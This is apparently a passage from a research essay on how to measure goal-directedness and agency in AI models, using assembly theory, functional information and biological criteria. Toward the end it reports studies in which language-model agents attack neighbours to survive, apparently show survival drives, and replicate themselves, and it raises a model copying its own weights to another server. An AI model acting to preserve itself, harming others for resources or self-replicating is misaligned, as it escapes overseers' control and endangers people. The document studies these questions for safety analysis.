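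To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. In the tower task, models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was slightly wrong. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

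The models had four tasks. Besides the tallest-tower task, they had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and then build such towers while the software sometimes changed their moves or inserted passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. The tests ran in March and April 2025 on eight models, all of which are now well behind the best.

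- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash** had the highest scores. They seemed to fall slightly short of 1 when they had to measure blocks, though the gap was within the margin of error. They scored very high at building from known heights, despite making mistakes.
- **Gemini 1.5 Pro** came next. In one run it measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.
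- **GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o** were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but no better than other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores.
- **Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo** were further from full use of their abilities than the three leading models.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Longer text didn't explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

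The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing another goal rather than lacking drive. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it would not identify the other one. It could also miss a model that held back throughout. If the model also did poorly on the separate parts of the task, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and its score would be too high.

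### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

The first examples are variations on a mouse looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, a mouse searching for it behaves no differently from one wandering at random. If the mouse is replaced by a stone, the stone can't move, so nothing it does is better or worse for getting cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is a perfect strategy for reaching it.

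The stone and the black hole are weak objections to MEG. A system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, which Rajcic and Søgaard concede may settle the case of the stone. They think the black hole case depends on how one sets up the problem. But if the goal is to end up in the black hole, going left and going right are equally good at every level of competence. The method therefore predicts each with probability one-half, and even a mouse that always goes left scores 0. It could score higher only if the investigator counted the side it fell in from as part of the outcome. The mouse without cheese also scores 0, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

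The objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or to keep food from other mice. Someone can always add another condition to a goal, and no score can compare all the versions. An experimenter can still separate the versions that matter, for example by offering the mouse bread, or by moving the coin in CoinRun. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, there may be no fact about which is right, but choosing between them would not improve predictions.

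Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An investigator could treat the second mouse as part of the first mouse's surroundings, but the score might change if the second mouse learned new habits. The same problem applies to AI agents that work with people and other agents.

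Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about finding goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different weights can do the same job. But the experiment shows only that these classifiers failed. Running each network on a few examples might well have revealed its task. Other researchers have read plans from the activations of networks that play Sokoban, and used those plans to change what the networks did.

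Some of the dispute is about the word "objective". Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability because it depends on what the observer knows and which explanations the observer considers. But two investigators who agree on the outcomes, the candidate goals and the environment should get the same MEG score, and new behaviour can show that their preferred goal predicts badly. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations as conditions change, without first deciding what goals the agents have.

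## Traces of selection in complex objects

Scientists looking for life on another planet may have only a dust sample, with no behaviour to observe. They can still ask whether the objects in it are too complex and too numerous to have formed by chance. Assembly theory, developed by the chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues, offers a way to measure this. It tests for selection rather than goals, but training is a form of selection, so the test might seem to suit a trained network.

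### Steps and copies

An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps that builds it from basic parts, when anything already built can be used again. Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, give the example of "abracadabra", which has an index of 7 if the parts are single letters:

1. a + b = ab
2. ab + r = abr
3. abr + a = abra
4. abra + c = abrac
5. abrac + a = abraca
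6. abraca + d = abracad
7. abracad + abra = abracadabra

Adding the eleven letters one at a time would take ten steps. Reusing "abra" saves three.

For molecules, the parts are chemical bonds. *Metrology of Complexity* (Walker, 2026) gives an index of 7 for the amino acid asparagine, 12 for the amino acid tryptophan, and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells. *The Physics of Causation* (Cronin and Walker, 2026) gives an index of 23 for Taxol, a cancer drug from the bark of the Pacific yew.

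A high assembly index alone is weak evidence of selection, because chance often produces intricate objects too. Spilled gravel lands in a complicated arrangement, but that exact arrangement will almost certainly never occur again. Assembly theory therefore also uses copy number, the number of identical copies of an object. A gram of yew bark contains about 10¹⁶ molecules of Taxol, so something must be making it reliably.

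In 2023 Abhishek Sharma and colleagues combined the two numbers in the assembly equation:

A = Σ e^a × (n − 1) / N

The sum runs over the different types of object in a sample. For each type, a is the assembly index and n is the copy number. N is the total number of objects in the sample. A type with only one copy adds nothing, and each extra assembly step multiplies a type's contribution by e, about 2.7.

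Cronin and Walker's 2026 version of the equation replaces n − 1 with n, explicitly excludes objects that appear only once, and multiplies the total by a constant. Suppose a sample of ten words contains "abracadabra" twice and eight other words once each. The 2023 equation gives e⁷ × 1/10, or about 110, while the 2026 version gives about 219 before the constant is applied. With 10,000 copies of each object, the two versions would hardly differ, so the change matters only for very small samples.

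### The threshold of about 15

In 2021 Stuart Marshall, Cronin and colleagues tested the theory with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. A molecule that takes many steps to build tends to break into many different fragments, so researchers can estimate the index by counting them, even without knowing the molecule's structure. The instrument detects a molecule only if there are at least about 10,000 copies, so everything it detected had a high copy number.

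The samples included living material, meteorites, simple chemical mixtures and some whose origin the analysts did not know. Only samples from life or technology contained molecules with an index above about 15. Cronin and Walker put the highest value from non-living material at about 13. A low index doesn't rule out life, since cells make plenty of tryptophan, whose index of 12 is below the threshold.

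Cronin and Walker also give a theoretical reason to expect a threshold. They imagine a sample with no selection, in which each step opens up b new possibilities and matter spreads evenly over all of them. After d steps, the expected number of copies of any one object is:

N / (1 + b)^(d + 1)

With 10²⁰ objects and b = 12, the formula gives about 25,000 copies at 13 steps, which the instrument could detect, and about 2,000 at 14 steps, which it couldn't. But they chose b = 12 because it reproduces the observed limit of 13, so the match doesn't confirm the theory. The formula is more useful for showing how slowly the limit rises with sample size. For as many objects as there are atoms in the observable universe, they estimate a limit of about 71 steps.

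This null model assumes that matter is spread evenly, which never happens in real chemistry because some reactions are faster than others. Assembly theorists use "selection" broadly, for everything from differences in reaction rates to natural selection on genes. A result above the threshold is therefore evidence that something strongly favoured certain objects, but not necessarily that they were useful to anything.

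### Do minerals break the rule?

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for complex objects that form without life. They studied molecule-like clusters that assemble in water before some minerals crystallise. The calculated assembly indices ranged from 2 for the simplest clusters to 21 for those in two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite. ATP's index is also 21, so they concluded that an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life.

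In *Experimental Measurement of Assembly Indices are Required to Determine The Threshold* (2024), Walker, Mathis and colleagues objected that nobody had measured these values. The clusters are unstable, and an instrument probably couldn't confirm their indices. They also argued that the threshold of 15 was found experimentally for covalently bonded organic molecules, and that a material with different building blocks should have a different threshold. Hazen's group answered in *Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required'* (2024) that calculated values still bear on the theory's central premise. They said it was still an open question where the threshold lies and whether organic and inorganic molecules share one.

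Walker and colleagues have a good case against applying the threshold of 15 to minerals. But their insistence on measuring the index seems too strict, since researchers learned to read it from fragments by comparing the fragments with calculated values. Their defence also makes the theory harder to apply to other materials. If every material needs its own threshold, a high index in a new material is weak evidence of selection until someone has examined many samples that selection did not produce. Siebert and colleagues say that researchers have established a threshold by experiment only for organic molecules, which leaves neural networks without one.

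### Is the index just compression?

Hector Zenil's research group thinks assembly theory adds nothing to older measures. In *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant*, Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024) argue that the assembly index is equivalent to Shannon entropy, which in its simplest form depends only on how often each symbol occurs. They also argue that the index belongs to the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods, which shorten data by replacing repeated stretches with references. They report a correlation of 0.874 between the index and one such method, LZW. They say that ordinary compression separates organic from inorganic compounds at least as well on the same data, and that the separation comes entirely from molecular length.

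The theory's supporters Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues replied in 2025 with *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, which compares the strings "zbzbzc" and "zzzbbc". Both contain the same letters, so they have the same entropy, but the first has an index of 4 because "zb" can be reused, and the second has an index of 5. They also rearranged a 16-letter string many times and found a correlation of only 0.25 between the index and LZW. They think the high correlations arise because large objects score high on every measure of complexity, so each side is accusing the other of measuring size.

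Ozelim and colleagues had already objected, in response to an earlier draft, that strings of one short length are a poor test because the measures converge as strings grow. That may well be true of typical long strings from a random source, but it isn't true of every string. Bieniawski (2026), in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*, points out that repeated doubling builds a row of 64 zeros in 6 steps, while one Lempel–Ziv method needs 18. For some families of strings, the gap grows without limit.

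Masierak (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index*, proves that a string's assembly index equals the number of joining rules in the smallest grammar that generates it, a quantity already studied in compression research. Zenil's group was therefore right that the index is a kind of compression, but wrong to equate it with Lempel–Ziv or entropy. The proof does not settle which measure is better at detecting life, which would have to be tested on samples matched for size.

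Masierak also proves that calculating the index is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Kempes and colleagues had offered a proof in 2025, but Masierak objects that it allowed only a list of joining steps fixed in advance. *Assembly Addition Chains* (2025) reports that existing programs struggled with strings of more than 32 symbols. For the most complex strings of each length, Bieniawski obtained exact values up to a length of 85 with two available symbols and 49 with four. In *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025), Vimal, Parzych and colleagues expect the computation needed for molecules to grow exponentially with the number of bonds.

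Approximating the index takes much less computation than calculating it exactly. The best of the eight methods Bieniawski tested overestimated the index by about 5 per cent on average. Anyone studying a network with billions of weights would have to rely on such estimates, but Siebert and colleagues warn that using them carelessly can put an object on the wrong side of a threshold.

### Comparing with a run without selection

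Artificial life researchers can often watch selection happen instead of inferring it from the traces it leaves. In 1992, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a way to measure it. They give each component of an evolving population, such as a gene, a counter that rises for as long as the component stays in use. Harmful components soon disappear, while useful ones persist and build up high counts. They called this evolutionary activity and argued that it gives the idea of purpose in biology an objective meaning.

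A useless gene can also persist by luck. Bedau, Packard and their colleagues therefore compare the real population with a "neutral shadow", a second population with the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at each moment, but in which the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. If only one new gene in a hundred lasts more than 50 generations in the shadow, a gene that lasts 400 generations in the real population probably persisted because of selection.

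The comparison doesn't exclude hitchhiking genes. If a useless gene sits beside a useful one and offspring inherit the two together, both counters rise. Activity well above the shadow therefore shows that selection favoured either what the gene does or something inherited with it.

To adapt this to a neural network, a developer could save copies of the network throughout training and measure how long each internal feature stays in use. For the shadow, the developer could train the same network with the rewards shuffled between attempts, so that they no longer depended on what the network did. A feature that lasted much longer with real rewards than with shuffled ones would probably be either a hitchhiker or a feature that training had favoured.

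CoinRun shows why this isn't enough to find a goal. If the developer counted how long the habits of going right and getting the coin lasted, the two counts would rise together and far exceed the shadow's. Counting features inside the network might separate the two habits, but only if the developer already knew which feature tracked the coin and which tracked the rightward direction.

### How rare is the ability?

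Neither assembly theory nor evolutionary activity requires anyone to say what an object is for. Kempes and colleagues deliberately leave function out, because an object can always acquire a new use, while the minimum number of steps to build it is fixed. But they treat copy number as an indirect sign of function. For example, a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome probably still works if the genome contains many copies of it.

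Functional information starts from function instead. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed it in 2003, and he and Robert Hazen, who later led the mineral study, developed it with two colleagues in 2007:

functional information = −log₂ (fraction of all configurations that perform the function at least as well)

If half of all configurations perform as well, the result is 1 bit, and if one in a thousand does, it is about 10 bits.

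A single artificial neuron is simple enough to analyze completely. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a third number, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. If the weights and the third number can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. The task is to output 1 only when both inputs are 1, so a correct setting must give the right output for all four possible pairs of inputs.

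| Standard | Settings that meet it | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| All four cases right | 1 of 27 | 4.75 bits |
| At least three right | 15 of 27 | 0.85 bits |
| At least two right | 21 of 27 | 0.36 bits |

Even a neuron that always outputs 0 gets three out of four right. Functional information accounts for this by comparing performance with that of arbitrary settings.

Walker objects that researchers can rarely count all the configurations that evolution selects from, and that they have to pick a known function first. The first objection is weaker for neural networks, because a developer knows exactly how many weights there are and what values they can take. The hard part is finding what fraction of the possible settings work. For an ability measured at 100 bits, a developer would have to try about 10³⁰ random settings to find one that performed as well.

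Her second objection applies in full. On CoinRun's training levels, the settings that reach the coin would be much the same as those that reach the right-hand end, so the trained player would have similar functional information for both. If the coin were moved, functional information for reaching it would fall, because more settings could match the player's poorer performance. This would reveal the difference between the two goals, but a developer who moved the coin would see that difference without calculating anything.

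A system can also score high without pursuing the outcome. Very few random networks can tell cats from dogs, so a network that can has high functional information, but it takes no steps to bring about any outcome.

### A million copies of noise

The assembly test gives sensible results for most of the five test systems if it is read as a test for selection. A bacterium contains vast numbers of ATP molecules, so it passes. No two hurricanes are identical, so a hurricane has a copy number of one and adds nothing to the total. A thermostat passes because a factory makes thousands of the same elaborate device. But its plastic cover may pass too, and the thermostat's result would be the same whatever temperature someone set.

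A long answer from a language model has a high index, but usually only one copy exists. Each run of a language-model agent is also unique, but the model's weights may exist in thousands of copies, so an investigator might apply the test to them instead.

Suppose someone fills a file with a million random weights, each with 256 possible values, and a server makes a million copies. A counting argument shows that the file's assembly index is almost certainly above 200,000. A path of 200,000 steps chooses two pieces at each step from a stock of at most about 200,000, so there are fewer than 2 to the power of 7.1 million such paths. There are 2 to the power of 8 million possible files, so nearly all of them need more than 200,000 steps. The file therefore has a high assembly index and a high copy number, but a network with these weights would output nonsense and pursue no goal.

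Cronin and Walker could fairly reply that the test has worked, because they count technology as a product of life and the million copies required a person and a computer. Kempes, Walker and colleagues (2024), in the earlier draft of their reply to Zenil's group, describe a similar case in chemistry. When an experimenter makes a complex molecule, the selection comes from the experimenter, which they call "contamination" of causality. But the person would have copied any other random file just as readily, so nothing about the network's weights explains why there are so many copies, and the result is not evidence about the network.

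Training wouldn't make the file stand out either. Random files already have close to the highest possible index for their size, so training can hardly raise it, and any repetition it introduced would lower it.

Computers also undermine one defence of the index. Kempes and colleagues imagine a long molecule whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can calculate those digits, but they argue that this is irrelevant to how such a molecule could form, because there were no computers before life to run the program. A data centre does have computers, and a few lines of code can produce a million random-looking weights from one starting number, so the number of joining steps is a poor guide to how hard the file was to make.

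Fakhouri (2025), in *Assembly Theory Provides a Measure of Specified Complexity*, points out that copy number can hide the effects of selection because objects with trivial differences count as different types. For example, if a thousand companies each fine-tune the same model slightly, they create a thousand different files with one copy each, even if the models behave almost identically. Fakhouri builds on the work of William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, but this point doesn't depend on Dembski's work.

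### The same circuit in different networks

A fairer count would include only what training produced, excluding copies that people made. Researchers could train many networks, each from its own random starting weights, and look for the same circuit in all of them. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. A circuit's copy number would be the number of networks that developed it independently.

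To find matching circuits in two networks, researchers would have to compare what the circuits do, for example by giving both networks the same inputs and checking that ablating each circuit has the same effect. Comparing the weights directly wouldn't work, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order.

The networks would also have to be independent. The 56 models in AuditBench all started from Llama 3.3 70B, so a circuit they share may have been inherited from it and should count only once. For a null model, researchers could use untrained networks with the same design and networks trained on scrambled data. A circuit that also appeared in those would be a product of the architecture or the training method. Researchers would also need these comparisons to set a new threshold, because the threshold of 15 does not apply to circuits.

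Induction heads are a good candidate for a trace of selection in language models. These attention heads look for an earlier appearance of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has already mentioned "Marta Kowalski", they make "Kowalski" more likely after the next "Marta". Catherine Olsson and colleagues found them in models of many sizes in 2022. Models probably keep developing them because text repeats itself, and predicting repetition improves the training score.

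A high count would therefore be good evidence that a circuit helps with whatever the training rewards, but not evidence of a goal. An induction head, for example, repeats a surname whether or not that serves any purpose in the conversation. Even if researchers found the same planning circuit in fifty Sokoban networks, they would learn mainly that planning helps in Sokoban. To find out what a network was planning to do, they would still have to read its plans and change them, as Bush and colleagues did.

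The count could also miss the goals that matter most. If one of fifty training runs produced a network with an unusual aim, the circuit behind that aim would have a copy number of one. The developer might still choose that network for release and run it on thousands of servers.

### Selected, selected for, and pursuing

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy to distinguish selecting objects that have a property from selecting them for that property. The toy contains balls of several sizes on a stack of trays whose holes get smaller toward the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the lowest tray. These all happen to be green, so the toy has selected green balls, but it selected them because they are small.

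Assembly theory can at best show that something was selected. Measures of evolutionary activity show the same thing with a better null model. To show what it was selected for, an investigator has to vary one property at a time. For example, if a sieve lets through only small balls and they are all green, painting some of the small balls red would test whether the sieve selects for size or colour. Even then, a system may pursue something other than what it was selected for.

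| Case | What the process favoured | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Copied random weights | Nothing about these weights | Outputs nonsense |
| Induction head | Better predictions of text | Repeats what came before |
| CoinRun player | Collecting coins | Mostly heads right |
| Sokoban network | Solving levels in few steps | Links boxes to targets, without comparing route lengths |
| Agent told to keep a website running | Good results on its training tasks | Tries to keep this website running |

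The CoinRun player and the Sokoban network clearly pursue something, but an investigator who inferred their goals from their rewards would be wrong. The same is true of the maze network, which sometimes went to the corner although it had earned rewards only for cheese.

The website agent differs for another reason. Training may have favoured following instructions in general, but it can't have favoured keeping this particular site running, because the site may not have existed then. The goal came from the prompt, so anyone who applied these tests to the weights alone would find no trace of it. A thermostat's target similarly comes from whoever last turned the dial.

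A record of what training rewarded is still a good source of candidate goals. For CoinRun, an investigator could list everything that regularly accompanied reward in the training levels, such as the coin, the right-hand end and the tall wall there, and then separate them in new levels. The list would have included the player's real goal, which the designers never intended.

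## Language models judged by criteria for living agents

One school of theoretical biology holds that an agent's standards of success have to arise from its own activity, so it does not count the CoinRun player, the website agent or the thermostat as agents. Its members developed their criteria with bacteria in mind, and some have since applied them to language models.

### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared existing definitions of an agent and found that they shared a core idea, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derived three conditions, all of which a system must meet, in their view, to be an agent.

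Individuality means that the system sets itself apart from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails this criterion because the container sets its limits. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. A cell needs no such observer because it makes its own parts and membrane.

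Interactional asymmetry means that the system, and not only its surroundings, drives the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues considered two ways to measure this and found exceptions to both. An investigator could check which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird spends hardly any and still steers. Or the investigator could check whether changes in the system predict later changes in the surroundings. That would struggle to separate a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls off it, since the two bodies move alike except for a split second at the start. Their own answer is that an agent changes the terms of the interaction:

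dS/dt = F(S, E), given Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), given Q

change in p = H(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The top two equations treat system and environment alike. The bottom one breaks this symmetry by letting the system alter some of the conditions (p) for a certain period. When the diver jumps, a few muscle movements replace the condition "standing on rock" with "falling through air", and gravity then pulls the diver down.

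Normativity means that the system regulates the interaction by standards that it can fail to meet and that come from its own organisation. A bacterium that fails to find food falls apart, whereas a planet can't fail to obey gravity.

Something can meet two of the three conditions without being the agent of what happens. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm of that person's. A kitten lying against its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets a need of its own, but the mother produces the warmth. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. The definition doesn't restrict agency to living things, so a machine could in principle qualify. But Barandiaran and colleagues want evidence about how the system is organised internally, and consider behaviour alone much weaker evidence.

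### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, went through the conditions for models like those behind ChatGPT.

A language model fails the individuality criterion because people build it and keep it running, while its own activity does not sustain it. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. The criterion does allow for individuals that are not held together by metabolism. A person's habits, for example, survive because the person keeps acting on them, and together they form an identity with its own norms, such as those of a philosopher who wants to write a good paper. But using a trained model does not change its weights, so the model can't form habits that way.

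A language model fails on normativity because the formula that scored it during training was external, and because it isn't at risk of falling apart if it does badly. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model's output has the structure of purposeful activity, since the model learned from text written by people with purposes, but they think the model lacks any concern for reaching the goal. As evidence, they point out that a model can often find the errors in its answer when asked, but never does so unprompted.

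That evidence no longer holds, because Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrected itself without being asked when McKenzie and colleagues steered it off topic. This was rare, and it doesn't prove that the norm the model followed was its own in the sense Barandiaran and Almendros require. But their argument that language models lack such a norm now has to rest on how the models are built rather than on their behavior.

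Language models only partly fail the criterion of interactional asymmetry. In their picture, a prompt pushes the model and it rolls downhill to the next output, with no internal state of its own. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model can influence what it does later. Engineers strengthen this effect by adding memory, planning, self-review, tools and other models to work with. The claim that the model has no internal state is also too strong, because the vectors stored for earlier tokens carry information that isn't in the text, such as Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit".

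Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" or a "library-that-talks". In their terms, a model that books a flight carries out an operation, whereas a person who completes the same task performs an action.

The table applies the conditions to the five test systems. The bacterium row follows Barandiaran and colleagues, and the last two rows follow Barandiaran and Almendros.

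| System | Individual? | Drives the interaction? | Standards of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hurricane | Doubtful | Unclear | No |
| Thermostat | No, a factory made it | Yes, it switches the heating | No, a person set the dial |
| Language model giving one answer | No | Mostly not | No |
| Language-model agent on a task | No | Partly | No |

The middle condition is loose, as the hurricane shows. A hurricane stirs up deeper, colder water, which cools the sea that feeds it. Whether this changes the conditions of the interaction (p) or is an ordinary effect on the environment (E) depends on how someone chooses to write the equations.

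A bigger problem for anyone looking for goals is that the thermostat and the language-model agent get almost the same marks, although they behave very differently in practice. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, wrote the code for Hintze's study of self-replicating models and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it and checked the results. Barandiaran and Almendros left open whether models could work even "as if" they were agents, because small errors add up when no person is there to catch them. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never repairs an earlier mistake, it has only a 36 per cent chance of completing a 50-step task correctly. But an agent that reads its error messages can make such repairs.

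Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge how much their verdict depends on one's view of the mind. They write that if the mind is essentially information processing, language models count as agents quite comfortably. Their verdict therefore classifies these systems under a given view of the mind, but doesn't predict how well they will pursue a task.

### Borrowed goals

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that when a machine seems to have agency, the agency belongs to the people who made it. They contrast organisms, which make the material they consist of, with software, which can run on different hardware. Every organism, they add, comes from an earlier organism, unlike a flame, which can start afresh. They also ask who would judge whether an AI's apparent action had succeeded, the AI or its creator. They conclude that only cells have even minimal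 agency, and that any harm from AI is entirely attributable to human designers and users.

Holding designers responsible for a machine is sensible, but it doesn't follow that the machine's goals are theirs. "Borrowed" describes the thermostat's 20°C target well, since a person had exactly that target in mind. It describes the CoinRun player's goal of going right poorly, because although an outside process produced that goal, its content didn't come from anyone. If machines only ever had their makers' goals, investigators could find those goals by reading the specification.

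Some critics doubt that agency is a useful idea even for bacteria. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) examine the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They call it theoretically unsound and find no evidence that thinking in terms of agency can advance experimental research. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally applied to human behaviour. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that such bold claims would need strong evidence, but thinks the two critics' target is very broad.

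Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend explanations in terms of goals on more practical grounds. They argue that these explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something might work, though they risk leaving things out. This defence doesn't depend on the system being alive, and it is close to the reasoning behind the scores developed by Orseau et al. and MacDermott et al., which researchers can already calculate for software.

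If biologists can't agree that calling bacteria "agents" adds anything, withholding the label from a language model tells us little. A criterion would be more useful if different people could apply it and get the same result. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) try to provide such a criterion with three conditions. The system must have a body, real or simulated, whose state limits what it can do and carries the consequences of its past actions. It must take part in exchanges that change both sides. And it must be precarious, meaning that its continuation depends on conditions that it regulates and that can fail.

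A chat model with no memory fails all three tests. A personal assistant that keeps notes on its user passes only the test for exchanges. A news recommender also passes only that test, since Chen and Chen count its choice of stories as a linguistic act and the user's clicks as a reply. But language-model agents on Masumori and Ikegami's grid, where an agent dies when its energy reaches zero, pass all three. The same GPT-4o weights therefore count as an agent on the grid but not in a chat window. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably not count GPT-4o as an agent even on the grid, because a programmer wrote the rule that removes dead agents and no agent there makes its own parts.

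Chen and Chen also built an agent that learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. When damage to its body lasted, its choice of words affected its survival. When they reset the body, the words still affected the partner but no longer affected the agent's survival. Experimenters can therefore switch an agent's precariousness on and off, and the agent keeps its skill at influencing people either way.

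### Models that reproduce

Hintze drops the requirement of self-maintenance and uses a Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and differences in reproductive success. When one of the small models samples a wrong character in the program that trains its offspring, the error is a mutation. Most mutations are fatal because they break the program.

To test whether selection could improve such a replicator, Hintze started with a deliberately bad one, which copied itself exactly only 5.5 per cent of the time. A population of 100 models evolved for 16 generations. Each model was given the same amount of computation, so models that needed less of it for training could produce more offspring, and models that copied accurately had more working offspring. By the end, 92 per cent of copies were exact. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and every surviving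 model had both.

An earlier version selected parents only for the speed of replication. One mutant replicated very fast because it barely trained its model. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Other experiments tested what the replicators could carry. One lineage carried a table of rules for a block-catching task like that of Albantakis's animats. Selection acted on this task, and the table was perfect after 107 steps. Another lineage carried a short story that had no effect on selection. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and nearly half its length.

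Hintze also let models pass on their weights directly, with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but 12 survived because a mutation had turned the line of code that alters the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. These populations then made perfect copies of themselves, so they could no longer evolve.

Reproducing a useful model is much harder. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, generate text to train a blank copy of itself. After training on 2 billion tokens, which takes about two days on a rented high-end chip, the copy reproduced the program almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over chance on standard tests. Producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Writing a replicator is easier. Five of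 nine flagship models given a description of the task wrote a program whose offspring could reproduce.

These small models satisfy the Darwinian definition, but none of them is trying to reproduce. Each emits a text it has memorised, and the surrounding software carries out the rest of the process. A large model that copies its own weights file to another server as part of a plan fails the definition, because exact copies provide no variation for selection to work on. A safety team would have far more reason to worry about the large model, so the Darwinian test ranks the two kinds of model in the wrong order.

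### Agents that have to pay their way

OpenLife was an attempt to give language models norms based on their own persistence by making agents pay for their own computing. The agents could write a book or a thousand pieces of music, but they couldn't cover their costs. Masumori and colleagues describe how a model that is good at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding and solving the problems that would help it persist, a difference that bears directly on the three conditions.

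The researchers also tracked spontaneous messages, which they defined as those an agent sent when nobody had written to it in the previous 15 minutes. These messages went from rare to dominant during the experiment. But the software wakes each agent on a schedule, so some of them are responses to a timer. The agents can change the interval, which gives them more control than a chat model has, but they still run within software that people maintain.

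To assess individuality, the researchers measured how easily a computer could tell the agents apart by what they wrote when nobody had messaged them. The score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level. The agents remained hard to tell apart in conversation with one another. Their self-directed writing comes closest in this study to the habits that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, since what an agent writes about itself shapes what it does next. But the measure picks up subject matter, as Masumori and colleagues note, so it would also distinguish a folder of notes on music from a folder of notes on essays.

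The researchers saw no agent grab resources or try to escape containment. They don't offer this as a safety guarantee, because people monitored the agents, controlled their budgets and were ready to stop them.

### A drive to survive, or a job to finish?

In a harsher test than the one with poison, Masumori and Ikegami's grid study placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so each agent could survive for about 20 steps, or roughly 20 more if it killed the other. The prompt listed attacking and sharing among the possible actions, without a recommendation to do either.

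GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy in 83 per cent of trials. One agent apologised to its neighbour and explained that it needed the energy to survive.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change suggests a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when told it was playing a game. The change could equally suggest that GPT-4o was continuing the kind of story the prompt set up, and that stories about starvation contain more killing than stories about games.

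There are too few trials to support a firm conclusion either way. The results fit six trials per condition, in which case GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

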